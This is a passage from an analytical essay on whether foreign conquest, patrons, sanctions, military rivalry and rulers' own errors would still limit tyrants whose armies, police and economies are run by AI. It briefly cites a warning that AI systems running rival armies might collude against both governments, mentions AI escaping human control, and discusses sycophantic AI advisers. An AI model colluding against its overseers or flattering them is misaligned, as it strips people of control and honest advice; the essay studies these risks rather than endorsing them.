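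Disobedient soldiers and restless workers have also made it easier for rulers who had doubts to give in. Hackenberg had only minutes to decide, with a depleted militia and a crowd nine times the size of his force, and he could tell his superiors that he had no other choice. An official with enough machines to clear the ring road would have had to refuse on principle, which few people do, though Lieutenant Buchmann did in Browning's account.

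### Manufacturing belief

An automated regime might try to restore its legitimacy with the kind of AI propaganda that Amodei fears. Przeworski knows of no evidence that manipulating information has ever saved an autocrat who would otherwise have fallen, and suspects it is "at most a fig leaf when things go badly". He thinks people can judge results for themselves, and that peasants from around the Chinese city of Chongqing whose incomes have doubled every five years do not need to be told they are better off.

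Kotkin likewise observes that people do not simply accept what their government tells them, though they forgive some falsehoods if other parts of the story match their experience. Russians and Chinese know their countries were once great empires, so they listen to leaders who promise to restore that greatness.

These judgements are about newspapers, broadcasts and schools, which give millions of people much the same message. An AI system could talk to each person every day, remember their doubts and answer them patiently, so its effect might be much greater. The historical evidence is also weaker than it looks because, as Przeworski admits, nobody can observe what people would have believed without the propaganda and censorship. He suggests that censorship often works because people do not think about information they never see.

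Persuasion would be most useful to a ruler who harmed people, but he would also find it hardest. If he used automated farms and factories to make everyone comfortable, many would support him without much persuasion, and his rule might not count as tyranny. If he starved them, the AI would have to win their support despite their hunger. It might do better at convincing a comfortable majority that a persecuted minority deserved its treatment. Przeworski notes that many people supported violent repression during Stalin's purges and in Nazi Germany, partly because they shared the prejudices behind it or gained from it.

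But a regime would not need people to believe in it if it could stop them from finding out how many others did not. On 9 October, everyone in the Leipzig crowd could see tens of thousands of others. If surveillance stopped crowds from forming and fake accounts praised the government, people who privately opposed the regime might each think they were alone. This would prevent an organised alternative from appearing, which on Przeworski's view is enough for the regime to survive.

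The ruler might be the most important person to persuade that his rule is legitimate. If his doubts could end a regime that nobody else could end, an AI adviser that reassured him every day of his right to rule would remove one of his few remaining reasons to give up power.

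## Foreign pressure and rivalry between states

A ruler who had automated his army, ministries and factories could still be overthrown by a foreign army, even if all his subjects obeyed him. Foreign states have seldom removed dictators. In Svolik's count they removed 16 of 303, about one in twenty. But they can also pressure a ruler without invading. An ally can stop sending him fuel and weapons, trading partners can impose sanctions, and a stronger neighbour can frighten him into changing how he governs.

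### Conquest

The Khmer Rouge, a communist movement led by Pol Pot, took over Cambodia in April 1975. In less than four years they shot, starved or worked to death roughly a fifth or more of its people. Nobody inside the country managed to stop them. Vietnam, whose border villages they had repeatedly raided, invaded in late December 1978 and took the capital in about two weeks.

Idi Amin lost Uganda in much the same way. He sent troops into Tanzania in October 1978, and the Tanzanian army drove them out and captured Kampala the following April. Neither the foreign recruits who had helped him survive a rebellion in 1974 nor the soldiers Libya sent him could hold the capital. Both regimes had weakened their armies with purges, but both had enough men willing to kill civilians, and neither fell because its subjects stopped cooperating.

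The political scientist Alexander Downes collected cases of this kind for his book *Catastrophic Success*. James Lee Ray's review of the book puts the total at about 120 imposed regime changes between 1816 and 2008, or about one every nineteen months. Many of the deposed leaders were not tyrants. For example, Jacobo Árbenz, whom the United States helped to overthrow in 1954, was Guatemala's elected president.

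Civil war often follows foreign-imposed regime change. Estimates of how often it breaks out within ten years range from around a third of cases (NDTV, *A History Of US-Led Regime Changes And Their Disastrous Consequences*) to more than 40% (Bunk, *Regime Change Doesn’t Work*). Some of these countries would have had civil wars anyway, which is why Downes used statistical controls. Ray thinks Downes could have chosen better controls, because controlling for something that regime change itself causes hides part of its effect.

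Responsible Statecraft's *No way around it, all regime change policies are bound to crash* (2021) summarises Downes's two explanations for the violence. First, the defeated army falls apart, and its men disperse with their weapons and start an insurgency. Second, the new leader has to please both the foreigners who installed him and the people he governs, who usually want different things. Downes (2021) argues in *Foreign-Imposed Regime Change and the Survival of Leaders* that rivals are therefore more likely to remove such a leader by force, especially if the invader replaced the previous leader but largely neglected institutions.

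Cambodia had both problems. Pol Pot and many of his fighters escaped to the Thai border and fought Vietnam's chosen ruler, Heng Samrin, for a decade. The new government was also a one-party dictatorship. One of its ministers, Hun Sen, became prime minister in 1985, stayed in office until 2023 and then passed the job to his son. Even so, the mass killing stopped, which mattered more to most Cambodians than anything else about the new regime.

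Both of Downes's mechanisms exist because armies and governments consist of people. A defeated army of drones would leave no soldiers to take their rifles home, and a conqueror with enough machines would not need a local president who was acceptable to the population. An automated state might be harder to conquer, since its forces would not run away. But once another automated state had conquered it, the new ruler could probably hold it more securely than Vietnam held Cambodia. How its people fared would then depend on whether the new ruler was better than the old one.

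### The loss of a patron

In Rhodesia, now Zimbabwe, fewer than one person in twenty was white. Ian Smith's government declared independence from Britain in 1965 to avoid majority rule. The United Nations imposed sanctions, but South Africa and the Portuguese colony of Mozambique let Rhodesia's trade through. Mozambique became independent in 1975 and closed the border in March 1976, which left Smith dependent on South Africa for most of his fuel and ammunition.

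That same month, Smith said he did not believe in black majority rule in Rhodesia, "not in a thousand years". In September he agreed to introduce it within two years. In the months between, the South African prime minister, John Vorster, had slowed deliveries of fuel and ammunition and withdrawn helicopter crews, and the American secretary of state, Henry Kissinger, had pressed both men for a settlement. Smith then spent three years trying to keep as much white power as he could, while the war got worse. In 1980 Rhodesia held its first election open to all adults on equal terms under British supervision.

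Smith had no soldiers or money to spare. He was fighting guerrillas and calling up white men for longer and longer periods, so South Africa's pressure may have worked only because he was already in trouble. But he had not lost a major battle that year, and it is hard to see what else could have changed his position so completely in six months.

Vorster wanted better relations with Washington and with black African governments, and he did not want a growing war on his border. He had no objection to white rule, since he was running apartheid at home. A patron can therefore end a tyranny for reasons unrelated to its victims, as the Soviet Union did when it stopped guaranteeing East Germany's survival. Foreign governments can also help tyrants rise, and Wright and Escribà-Folch describe how they did so for personalist dictators (those who dominate their own party and army) in several countries,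 including Iraq, Libya and North Korea.

Automation would replace only some of what a patron supplies. Smith could have done without South African helicopter crews if he had owned autonomous helicopters, but he would still have needed fuel for them. A ruler who made his own fuel, weapons and chips would not depend on a patron, but relying on a foreign AI supplier would give him a new one.

### Sanctions

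Abel Escribà-Folch and Joseph Wright studied dictatorships between 1960 and 1997 and found that sanctions made personalist rulers more likely to lose power, including through coups, but had little effect on military and one-party regimes. Those regimes usually responded by collecting more tax at home and spending more on repression and on rewards for their supporters. Personalist rulers tend to have weaker tax offices and pay their supporters out of foreign aid and taxes on trade.

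Suppose a personalist ruler has an income of 100, of which 70 comes from trade, and needs 60 to keep his generals and ministers loyal. If sanctions cut his trade income by two-thirds, he has about 53 left and cannot pay everyone. If he had replaced most of these people with machines that cost 10 to run, the same sanctions would leave him with about five times what he needs. So if sanctions weaken such rulers by interrupting payments to insiders, automation would remove much of that effect.

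Saddam Hussein's Iraq shows how much a personalist ruler could survive even without machines. The UN banned almost all trade with Iraq in August 1990, after Iraq invaded Kuwait. The economy collapsed, and many Iraqis went hungry. Saddam smuggled oil to pay his security services, and his government's food rations made ordinary people more dependent on it. He was still in power when the United States invaded nearly thirteen years later. Escribà-Folch and Wright's finding is about averages, so one survivor does not refute it, but Iraq shows that a ruler can shift most of the hardship of sanctions onto his subjects.

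Kotkin argues that authoritarian regimes can survive with little or no economic growth but not without cash, and that their best source of it is oil, gas and minerals sold on world markets. China, India and Turkey have bought close to $400 billion of Russian oil since 2023, and oil and gas revenue has covered as much as a quarter of the cost of Russia's war in Ukraine. He therefore recommends sanctions on the foreign refineries that buy the oil. But sanctions fail if even a few large customers refuse to join them, and Russia has assembled a fleet of old tankers to reach those customers.

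A largely self-sufficient automated economy would need less foreign cash than Russia does. It might still need imported chips, which, unlike oil, come from a handful of companies. A chip embargo would do the most harm before a ruler had finished automating. After that, it would slow his improvements and stop him from replacing worn-out machines, but the machines he already had could keep working.

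### Reform under military pressure

Losing to other states has sometimes led rulers to treat their subjects better. Russia lost the Crimean War to Britain, France and the Ottoman Empire in 1856. Five years later Tsar Alexander II abolished serfdom, which freed more than 20 million peasants who had belonged to private landowners.

The army was one reason Russia freed its serfs. A serf who became a soldier served for many years and gained his freedom, so Russia had to keep a huge, expensive standing army. Its rivals could train young men, send them home and call them back in a war. The Russian government was reluctant to do this with serfs, because it would have put millions of men with military training back under their landlords' control. Emancipation removed this obstacle, and in 1874 the government introduced conscription for six years, followed by nine in the reserve.

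Historians disagree about how much weight to give the defeat. Alexander also feared that the peasants would free themselves if he did not act, and some of his officials thought serfdom was wrong or bad for the economy. He remained an autocrat, and the freed peasants had to pay for their land for decades. Still, the defeat made it much harder to argue that Russia could safely leave things as they were.

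A ruler who used machines to replace his subjects' cooperation would still face rival states. But such rivalry helped Russian peasants only because the tsar needed them as soldiers. A ruler who lost a war fought by machines would want better machines, and freeing his subjects would not help him get them. He might even spend less on their food and medicine to pay for the new equipment.

Rivalry could also push governments to automate their armies. Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, expects every country's armed forces to end up depending entirely on AI for protection against the others. A government that preferred to keep human soldiers, perhaps because they might refuse an illegal order, would fear defeat by one that replaced them. Such competition would weaken a domestic limit on tyranny without providing a substitute. Cotra also warns that the AI systems running two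 rival armies might cooperate against both governments, in which case the rivalry would protect neither country's people.

### North Korea

North Korea is the hardest case for the view that other states will limit tyranny. The Kim family has ruled it since 1948, and power has passed from father to son twice. The country lost Soviet aid when the Soviet Union collapsed, and a famine in the 1990s killed at least hundreds of thousands of people. Its rival, South Korea, built an economy dozens of times the size of the North's. None of this forced the Kims from power or made them loosen their control much.

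Sanctions have not done so either. The UN first imposed them in 2006 in response to North Korea's nuclear programme and tightened them severely from 2016. Kotkin describes how the regime found other sources of money. It once counterfeited American $100 bills on a large scale, and later hacked into foreign central banks and cryptocurrency exchanges. It also sends soldiers and labourers abroad for a fee.

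Nuclear weapons now make invading North Korea extremely dangerous, but the regime lasted 58 years before it tested one. Its artillery could already shell Seoul, and China had fought a war to save it in the early 1950s. Nuclear weapons made this protection stronger and less dependent on China's goodwill. The fates of other dictators have probably made the Kims more determined to keep them. Muammar Qaddafi gave up his nuclear programme in 2003, and NATO aircraft helped the rebels who overthrew him eight years later. Iran had no nuclear weapons when American and Israeli strikes killed its supreme leader on 28 February 2026. Fitzpatrick (2026) distinguishes this attack from the previous year's because regime change was one of its stated aims.

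A nuclear force takes far fewer people to operate than an army capable of deterring the same enemy. It is an early example of a technology that reduced a ruler's need for soldiers, though only against other states. The Kims cannot use it to control their own people, and for that they rely on a very large army, police force and network of informers. A nuclear-armed ruler who automated all three would be safer from foreign armies than Amin was and safer from his own subjects than Kim Jong Un is.

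A patron state's power over a tyrant helps the tyrant's subjects only if the patron is willing to use it. China could still limit Kim's power, since it supplies most of North Korea's oil and accounts for nearly all its recorded trade. It could use this leverage to force Kim to accept political change, as South Africa's John Vorster pushed Ian Smith to accept majority rule in Rhodesia. It has not done so, probably because it prefers a brutal neighbour to a collapsing one, or to a united Korea allied with the United States.

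### Amodei's doubts about deterrence and defence

Amodei considers the objection that other states would hold an AI-enabled autocracy in check, first through nuclear deterrence. He suggests that powerful AI might find and strike nuclear submarines, manipulate the people who operate nuclear weapons, or hack the satellites that detect launches. An autocracy might also take over a country by surveillance and propaganda alone, leaving no obvious moment to threaten a nuclear response. He accepts that none of this may be feasible, but thinks it too risky to assume so.

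A disarming strike would have to be almost perfect. To use invented figures, if a country had 40 nuclear weapons and an attacker's AI could destroy each with 99% reliability, the chance of destroying all of them would be about 67% (0.99^40). That leaves a one-in-three chance that at least one survives to hit the attacker's cities, a risk few governments would accept. At 99.9% reliability, the chance that at least one survives falls to about 4%. These calculations assume that the failures are independent, which they might not be. An attacker who disabled the command system could stop every weapon at once, and this is the sort of attack Amodei has in mind.

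His doubt applies to tyrants' weapons too. If superior AI could disarm a nuclear power, a democracy with better AI could disarm North Korea. Whether the end of deterrence favoured tyranny would depend on who had the better AI.

History gives some support to the idea that a state could be taken over without an obvious moment of attack. According to DW, the United States made 72 attempts to change the balance of power abroad in its favour during the Cold War. Of these, 64 were covert, and around 40% of the covert attempts succeeded. Secrecy meant that neither side had to decide whether to go to war. But the targets were mostly much weaker countries, and DW's example is the 1953 overthrow of Iran's elected prime minister, which strengthened the shah. The record suggests that states can interfere in other countries without provoking a war, but it doesn't show that they could take over a major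 nuclear power this way.

Amodei argues that countermeasures such as defensive drones and better cybersecurity would work only for a country with comparably powerful AI, so defense depends on the balance of power in AI. He fears that this balance could shift irreversibly, because each generation of AI helps to build the next. For example, if two countries started level and AI research doubled in speed every six months in one and every year in the other, after three years research would be 64 times as fast as at the start in the first country and eight times as fast in the second.

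Leads have been harder to keep than this suggests. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons for just four years, partly because of Soviet spies. Cotra says the leading American AI companies are within a few months of each other. Amodei himself thinks China is several years behind the United States in making advanced chips in quantity, and his first recommendation is to keep it behind by refusing to sell it chips or the machines that make them. A country's lead may therefore last longer if it depends on factories that are hard to copy than if it depends on software.

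He also overstates how closely a defender must match its enemy. If nuclear deterrence still works, a small country does not need as many drones as a large one, just as North Korea does not need an air force like America's. His second argument therefore depends on his first.

### Secure at home

Finally, Amodei replies that a balance of power might protect states from each other without protecting people from their own governments. Each state could repress its own population, which would have no powerful AI to resist with. He compares this outcome to George Orwell's novel *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, in which three great powers fight endlessly and none can defeat the others.

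This reply does not depend on AI defeating nuclear weapons, and the Cold War largely supports it. When Soviet tanks crushed an uprising in Hungary in 1956, the United States protested but did not fight. Stalin had established most of Eastern Europe's communist governments while only the United States had nuclear weapons. Rivals did give each other's subjects some help, such as radio broadcasts and a place to flee to. East Germans who escaped to the West through Hungary in 1989 helped bring down their government. A ruler with machines to guard his borders and monitor communications could cut off much of that help.

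Relying on rival states to overthrow a tyrant assumes that they would go to war to free his subjects. States have sometimes freed another country's people by going to war, but seldom as their main aim. India ended the Pakistani army's massacres in what is now Bangladesh in 1971, after millions of refugees had crossed its border, and it also gained by splitting its main enemy in two. Vietnam and Tanzania were responding to attacks on their own territory when they overthrew the Khmer Rouge and Idi Amin in 1979. Much of the world did not welcome the end of Khmer Rouge rule. China invaded Vietnam in retaliation, and the UN General Assembly continued to seat the Khmer Rouge's delegation as Cambodia's representatives.

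The Kosovo war is the strongest candidate for a war fought mainly to protect another state's people. In 1999 NATO, the Western military alliance, bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days to stop its forces' attacks on Kosovo's Albanians, who had no way to make the Serbian government listen. NATO's leaders also worried about refugees and the alliance's credibility, but the war is hard to explain without their concern for the Albanians. The bombing drove the Yugoslav army out of Kosovo but left President Slobodan Milošević in power until protests brought him down the next year.

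Governments' stated aims are a poor guide to their motives, and officials within one government sometimes disagree about those aims. Phenomenal World's *The Venezuela Illusion* (2026) compares the reasons American leaders gave for attacking Iran that February. President Trump spoke of liberation and promised to topple the regime. The secretary of state, Marco Rubio, called the attack pre-emptive, and Pete Hegseth emphasised destroying missiles, nuclear facilities and ships. According to DW, Hegseth also said it was "not a so-called regime change war". Because these statements conflicted, a population waiting for rescue could not have planned around any of them.

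An outside power may also be content to replace only the ruler. The United States removed Venezuela's dictator, Nicolás Maduro, in a raid in January 2026, although Downes and O'Rourke, in *The Regime Change Temptation in Venezuela*, had warned that an attempt to overthrow him would probably end badly. Fortune (2026) notes that most foreign policy analysts use "regime change" to mean transforming how a country is governed, not just replacing its personnel. By that definition, removing one man is not enough. A raid like this would be a serious threat to a ruler with an automated police force, but it might leave his subjects under a successor who inherited the same force and had promised the Americans better terms.

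Invaders have sometimes done much more. The Allies turned Germany, Italy and Japan into stable democracies after 1945, but only after fighting a world war, mostly because those countries had attacked them or their allies. According to the Belfer Center, foreign intervention can also restore an earlier democracy, as in France, Belgium and the Netherlands, but countries without favourable conditions face substantial barriers to becoming democratic even when outsiders try hard to help.

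Victors have a selfish reason to impose a new regime if it stops the defeated country from threatening them again, but the evidence that it does is mixed. A study of wars between states since 1914, cited by E-International Relations, found that peace lasted significantly longer when the victor imposed a new regime. Downes finds that regime change does not make conflict between the intervening state and its target less likely, according to a summary by the Institute for Security and Conflict Studies, which he co-directs. He studied imposed changes in general, including many small interventions, so both results could be right. If so, a state would have the most reason to replace a foreign tyranny strong enough to start a major war, which would also be the hardest kind to invade.

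Amodei hopes that the United States and its democratic allies will become predominant in AI, rather than relying on a balance of power. Predominance would let them contain autocracies and limit their worst abuses. He also wants an international taboo against mass surveillance and propaganda by powerful AI, and suggests treating some uses as crimes against humanity. Predominance might work where a balance would not, since the leading states could threaten a tyrant without fearing for their own cities. But it would give a few governments enormous power, and Amodei warns that democracies could turn the same tools on their own people. People living under tyrants elsewhere would also have to hope that the leading states cared enough to act, and the United States mostly did not act during its four years as the only nuclear power.

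### An estimate of how often every limit fails

In *Paths to extreme power concentration* (2026), a post linked to Forethought's newsletter and published on 26 November, an author writing as nonplus estimates a chance of about 23% that fewer than 25 people will end up controlling humanity's future. The estimate assumes that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, arrives this century and that AI systems reliably do what the people in charge of them intend.

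The chance of this happening is lower, because either assumption could fail. If there were a 60% chance that both held, for instance, the estimate would imply a probability of about 14% (0.6 × 0.23). That figure excludes futures in which AI systems escape human control, which would be no better for most people.

Routes that involve a head of government make up more than half of the 23%. In one of the two largest routes, an autocracy overtakes the democracies in AI, the outcome Amodei most wants to prevent. In the other, the elected leader of a democracy teams up with a leading AI company. Routes that involve only the head of an AI company add up to about 8 percentage points. nonplus thinks they are less likely mainly because a government can notice when one of its own companies is growing too strong and step in.

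The numbers are the author's own judgements. Some are gut estimates, and others come from a simple model whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates. The model makes the parts consistent, but the total is no more reliable than those inputs, and nonplus says the ranges are wide. The estimate is perhaps most useful for comparing the routes, because someone who thinks all the numbers are too high might still agree that governments are a bigger danger than companies acting alone.

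The 23% figure also leaves out a large part of what Amodei fears. If thirty dictators divided the world, each with his own automated army and none able to conquer the rest, nobody could expect help from abroad. The figure would not include this outcome, because more than 25 people would control the future.

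## Rulers' errors and what they cost the ruler

Some rulers removed by foreign armies, such as Idi Amin and Pol Pot, had provoked the invasion. If tyrants tend to make disastrous decisions because nobody dares to correct them, tyranny might limit itself even where nothing else limits it. But a decision can be disastrous for subjects and do little harm to their ruler. Mao Zedong's regime survived the Great Leap Forward, which killed tens of millions of people, whereas the Argentine dictator Leopoldo Galtieri lost power because of a ten-week war that killed fewer than a thousand.

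### The Great Leap Forward

Mao wanted China to industrialise faster than his colleagues thought wise. At party conferences in 1958 he attacked his main economic planners, Zhou Enlai and Chen Yun, until they confessed to being too cautious, and he promoted officials who shared his enthusiasm. The Great Leap Forward then merged farms into huge communes and moved about 41 million people out of farming, many of them into steelmaking. Peasants had little reason to work hard on land that was no longer theirs, and harvests fell by about 15% in both 1959 and 1960.

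During China's Great Leap Forward, local officials greatly exaggerated their harvests. In June 1958 a commune in Henan province claimed a wheat yield of about 15 tonnes a hectare. By September, officials in Guangdong were claiming about 450 tonnes of rice a hectare, some sixty times what Chinese paddies produce today. When Mao toured the countryside, villagers transplanted crops along his route to make the fields look dense, according to the Association for Asian Studies' *China's Great Leap Forward*.

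*Information Distortion in Hierarchical Organizations* (Fan, Xiong and Zhou, 2016) traces how these reports shaped policy. Mao's government knew that the figures were inflated, but not by how much. After marking them down, the vice-premier in charge of agriculture told Mao that the 1958 harvest would be 425 million tonnes, or 375 million at worst. The actual harvest was about 200 million. Mao worried about what to do with the expected surplus and proposed sowing less grain, so the sown area shrank by about a tenth in 1959. That year China's net grain exports were the highest of the 1950s and 1960s.

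In 1959 the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, sent Mao a private and deferential letter warning of exaggeration and waste. Mao made the party's leaders choose between them, and Peng spent the rest of the Great Leap under house arrest. Local officials saw that criticism was punished and went on hiding the famine. *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961* (Meng, Qian and Yared, 2015) puts the number of deaths at between 16.5 and 45 million.

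Fan and colleagues inferred what Mao's government knew from movements of grain. Beijing decided how much grain to take from each province, while provincial officials decided how much to sell back to hungry villages. By 1959, officials in the provinces with the worst famine were selling more back, which suggests that they knew about it. Beijing did not systematically favour those provinces until 1961. Mao seems to have grasped the scale of the famine only after October 1960, when he learned that many people had starved in Xinyang prefecture. He sent his bodyguards to their home villages to report what they saw. China's grain imports then rose from 66,000 tonnes in 1960 to 5.8 million in 1961.

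Other historians think Mao knew much earlier. Dikötter writes in *Mao's Great Leap to Famine* that Mao received many reports of the horror and pressed for more grain anyway. At a meeting in March 1959, Mao said, "It is better to let half of the people die" so that the rest could eat their fill. Some historians read this as a metaphor for cancelling half of China's industrial projects. Zhou (2016) argues from state archives, in *Re-examining the History of the Great Famine in China through Documentary Evidence*, that the failure was obvious early on and was deliberately ignored.

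A leader who knew about the famine and did not care might have kept exporting grain, so the grain movements alone don't show whether Mao was mistaken. The cut in the sown area is better evidence of a real mistake, because even a callous ruler would have had no reason to want less grain. But it is weak evidence of what Mao believed a year later. If he was ignorant of the famine, that was partly his own doing, since he had punished the people who tried to tell him.

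The peasants suffered for the error, but they seldom blamed Mao for the famine. He faced unusual criticism at a party meeting in 1962, and Fan and colleagues say that his deputy, Liu Shaoqi, largely sidelined him afterwards. According to the foreword to a monograph by Joffe, scholars disagree about what happened to Mao's power in those years. In any case, he launched the Cultural Revolution in 1966, destroyed Liu, and led China until he died in 1976.

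### The Falklands

Galtieri became president of Argentina in December 1981, almost six years into the rule of a military junta. The economy was in trouble, and many Argentines were angry about the people the junta had murdered. On 2 April 1982 his forces seized the Falkland Islands, a British territory that Argentina claims. The political scientist Daniel Treisman (2020), in *Democracy by mistake*, describes how Galtieri hoped to distract the public and restore the army's honour. He had thought a British response "scarcely possible, indeed absolutely improbable".

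An official Argentine inquiry later found that the junta had gambled on American support and on Britain letting the islands go, MercoPress (2012) reported. According to War on the Rocks' *New Revelations from Argentina's Falklands Campaign*, the American secretary of state warned Argentina's ambassador on the eve of the invasion that the United States would side with Britain, and President Reagan telephoned Galtieri to repeat the warning. By then the invasion force was already at sea, and recalling it would have been humiliating.

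Britain sent a task force 13,000 kilometres and retook the Falkland Islands. Argentina surrendered on 14 June 1982, after 649 of its people had died. Galtieri, the head of its military government, had to resign within days, and his successor held elections in October 1983.

The Chinese famine killed at least 25,000 people for every Argentine who died in the war, so the size of an error does not determine how much it harms the ruler. Mao's victims were peasants who could not organise, and he had already intimidated the colleagues who could have removed him. Galtieri had embarrassed the armed forces, which had put him in office and could remove him. He also could not hide the defeat, because a foreign government would announce its victory whatever the Argentine press said.

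### The dictator's dilemma

The economist Ronald Wintrobe used the term "dictator's dilemma" for one reason autocrats misjudge their situation. People who fear a ruler hide their opinions of him, so the more he frightens them, the less he knows about how much support he has. Suppose that 70 of a ruler's 100 generals support him. If criticism were safe, about 70 would say they supported him. If critics disappear, all 100 will say it, even if his real support has fallen to 20. He therefore has good reason to fear the generals who praise him, and frightening them more will not help.

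The same fear distorts reports about harvests and armies. In an economic model that Fan and colleagues use, a worker whose pay depends on his supervisor's opinion tells the supervisor what the supervisor already believes. A sensible supervisor allows for this, so his decisions are not systematically wrong, though they are less well informed. Mao's government allowed for it far too little, probably because Mao wanted the reports to be true.

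Mao had few other ways of finding out about shortages. The government had closed the private grain markets, so rising prices could not reveal them, and the newspapers were celebrating record harvests. The head of the national statistics bureau advised provincial directors to report whatever pleased their local leaders, but to keep the true figures in case Beijing ever asked for them. A ruler who chooses loyal subordinates over able ones makes this worse.

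Officials' fear explains Mao's error better than Galtieri's. There is little sign that Argentine officials knew Britain would fight and were afraid to say so. The junta seems to have believed what it wanted to, as elected governments sometimes do before wars.

### How often errors end autocracies

Treisman studied how often rulers gave way to democracy on purpose. He collected every episode since 1800 that met any of eight definitions of democratisation and dropped those in which he found no real reform. He examined the remaining 270 using more than 2,000 histories, diaries, diplomatic cables and other sources.

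He defines a mistake as choosing an option when a better one was available. *Democracy by Mistake*, his later essay for a general audience in Asterisk, gives the example of a regime choosing between one course of action with a 20% chance of survival and another with a 10% chance. Choosing the second is generally a mistake, even though the first would probably have failed too. A gamble that was worth taking is not a mistake just because it fails, and giving up power to avoid bloodshed is not a mistake either. But a ruler who reasons well from false beliefs does make a mistake, as Galtieri did.

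Treisman rated his confidence in each judgement on a five-point scale and counted only those he thought probable or very probable. Averaged across the eight definitions, rulers' mistakes helped to bring about 74% of the transitions. Rulers chose democracy deliberately in another 23%. In the remaining 3% they lost power without making any clear mistake. The mistakes were of ten types, and many rulers made several:

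| Mistake | Share of transitions |
|---|---|
| Alienating the army or security services | 26% |
| Repression that provoked more opposition | 22% |
| Mishandling an election or referendum | 22% |
| A major failure of domestic policy | 18% |
| A major failure of foreign policy | 17% |
| Alienating civilian allies | 15% |
| Refusing concessions that might have calmed opponents | 13% |
| Failing to repress or monitor opponents | 12% |
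| Concessions that strengthened opponents | 10% |
| Giving power to a secret democrat or a weak defender of the regime | 8% |

Because every ruler in the sample lost, whatever a ruler did last can easily look like a mistake. Treisman took several precautions. He rejected about 7% of possible mistakes because the alternative would have required too much earlier history to be different. A research assistant also reclassified 14 random cases, and both of them attributed 12 of the 14 to mistakes. But the assistant used the same sources and knew how each story ended, so their agreement shows that the coding is consistent but doesn't rule out hindsight bias.

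Warnings given before a ruler's fall are better evidence of his errors than judgments made afterward. In 1848 Adolphe Thiers begged King Louis-Philippe of France to extend the vote from about 0.5% of the population to 0.8%. The king refused and lost his throne. A ruler's later confession is weaker evidence, since he too knows how things turned out.

Even a clear mistake may not have decided a ruler's fate. The Romanian dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu let state television broadcast his last rally live, and viewers saw the crowd boo him. He could easily have had the rally recorded and edited first. But communist governments were falling all over Eastern Europe, so he might well have fallen anyway.

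The sample also leaves out every error that a dictatorship survived. The case list in Treisman's (2020) *Online Appendix to "Democracy by mistake"* includes China only for the revolution of 1911–12, so the Great Leap Forward is missing. Mistakes contributed to around 200 transitions. If autocrats made 400 mistakes this serious over the two centuries, about half led to democracy, but if they made 4,000, about one in twenty did. Nobody has counted them, and Treisman makes no claim about how often an error brings a ruler down.

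### Would AI advisers prevent these errors?

Amodei fears that powerful AI could give a ruler a "virtual Bismarck", after the Prussian statesman who united Germany through three short, successful wars. The AI could advise on diplomacy, military strategy, research and the economy, and on how to use drones, surveillance and propaganda. Such an adviser might have saved Galtieri. It could have studied British politics to judge whether Britain would fight, without relying on Argentine officials, and it would have had no career to protect.

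The political scientists Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 2022 that AI could deepen autocrats' delusions. Their systems would learn from data distorted by censorship and fear. If the systems then showed no problems, the ruler would continue his policies, and his officials would send in more flattering data. For example, an AI system trained on China's inflated grain reports of 1958 would have predicted an enormous harvest.

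Which of these is more likely depends on what the ruler wants to know. He can now estimate a harvest from satellite images without asking village officials, so he would be less likely to repeat Mao's mistake about grain. Opinions are harder to measure because people conceal them. He would learn much more about people's opinions from AI that read everyone's messages than from a parade, though people who know he is reading their messages will write more carefully.

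The ruler would also have to tolerate bad news. Amodei lists sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, among the faults developers have already seen in AI models. A ruler who had his AI adviser retrained whenever it annoyed him would end up with another flatterer, and the engineers who retrained it could distort its advice for their own ends.

Even an honest and brilliant AI adviser would help a ruler's subjects only where their interests matched the ruler's. If one had talked Galtieri out of invading the Falklands, it would have saved about 900 lives and probably prolonged a murderous dictatorship. One might have saved millions of people in China if Mao didn't know about the famine, but Dikötter argues that he did know, in which case the adviser would have told him nothing new.

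### A million false alarms

AI that looks for hidden opponents also makes errors. A system that scores people by risk needs a threshold above which it flags them, and lowering that threshold to miss fewer real opponents means flagging more innocent people. Jason Anastasopoulos and Jie Lian call this the autocrat's calibration dilemma in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*.

Suppose a country of 100 million people has 10,000 dissidents, and a detector catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of everyone else. It flags 9,000 dissidents and about a million other people, so fewer than 1% of those flagged are dissidents.

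The ruler could raise the threshold. Suppose the detector then catches half of the dissidents and wrongly flags one innocent person in 10,000. It raises about 10,000 false alarms and finds 5,000 dissidents, but it misses another 5,000, compared with 1,000 at the lower threshold. Each extra dissident caught at the lower threshold comes with about 250 more false alarms.

Anastasopoulos and Lian overstate their case when they say that no amount of processing power can change this arithmetic. If a second test with the same accuracy checked everyone the first had flagged, and the two made unrelated errors, 8,100 dissidents and about 10,000 innocent people would remain, so nearly half of the suspects would be real dissidents. In practice the tests would probably share some errors, since both would be trained on data from the same evasive population. Anastasopoulos and Lian are more convincing when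 they point out that people change their behaviour once they know what the system looks for, and that officials adjust the data to suit their targets.

During the pandemic, China's phone-based health codes sometimes raised false alarms, giving people who posed no risk a red code that could confine them to their homes. In 2022 officials in Henan reportedly turned codes red to stop people protesting about their frozen bank deposits. That November, protests against the lockdowns spread to many cities, and in December the government abruptly lifted most restrictions while detaining some of the protesters. The error led to the end of the policy, but Xi Jinping stayed in power.

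Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues report in *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence* (2026) that recorded incidents of dissent in China have kept rising as digital control has tightened. They suggest that surveillance may erode the public's trust, but accept that it has probably prevented some protests. In Iran, street cameras did not stop millions from joining an uprising in January 2026. The regime survived by killing protesters, perhaps more than 30,000. A ruler can apparently misjudge the public mood badly and stay in power if his forces will still shoot protesters.

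False alarms trouble a ruler mainly because arrests need police and because innocent people's relatives may protest, or may be police themselves. If machines made the arrests and cleared the streets, the dilemma would largely disappear for him. He could choose the low threshold and catch another 4,000 dissidents, even though a million innocent people would suffer from false alarms.

### Errors that would still end an automated autocracy

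Most of the mistakes in Treisman's study brought rulers down because of how officers, allies or crowds responded, and an automated army would remove most of that danger. A ruler could still lose a war or, like Franco, choose an heir who dismantled the regime. Failures of foreign policy contributed to 17% of the transitions and giving power to the wrong person to 8%, so together they played a part in at most a quarter. An automated army would probably have prevented some of those too. Galtieri fell because his fellow commanders turned on him, and British troops never approached Buenos Aires. With an army of machines that obeyed only him, he might have lost the Falklands and remained president. But a ruler with such an army could still fall as Amin did, when Tanzania's army captured his capital.

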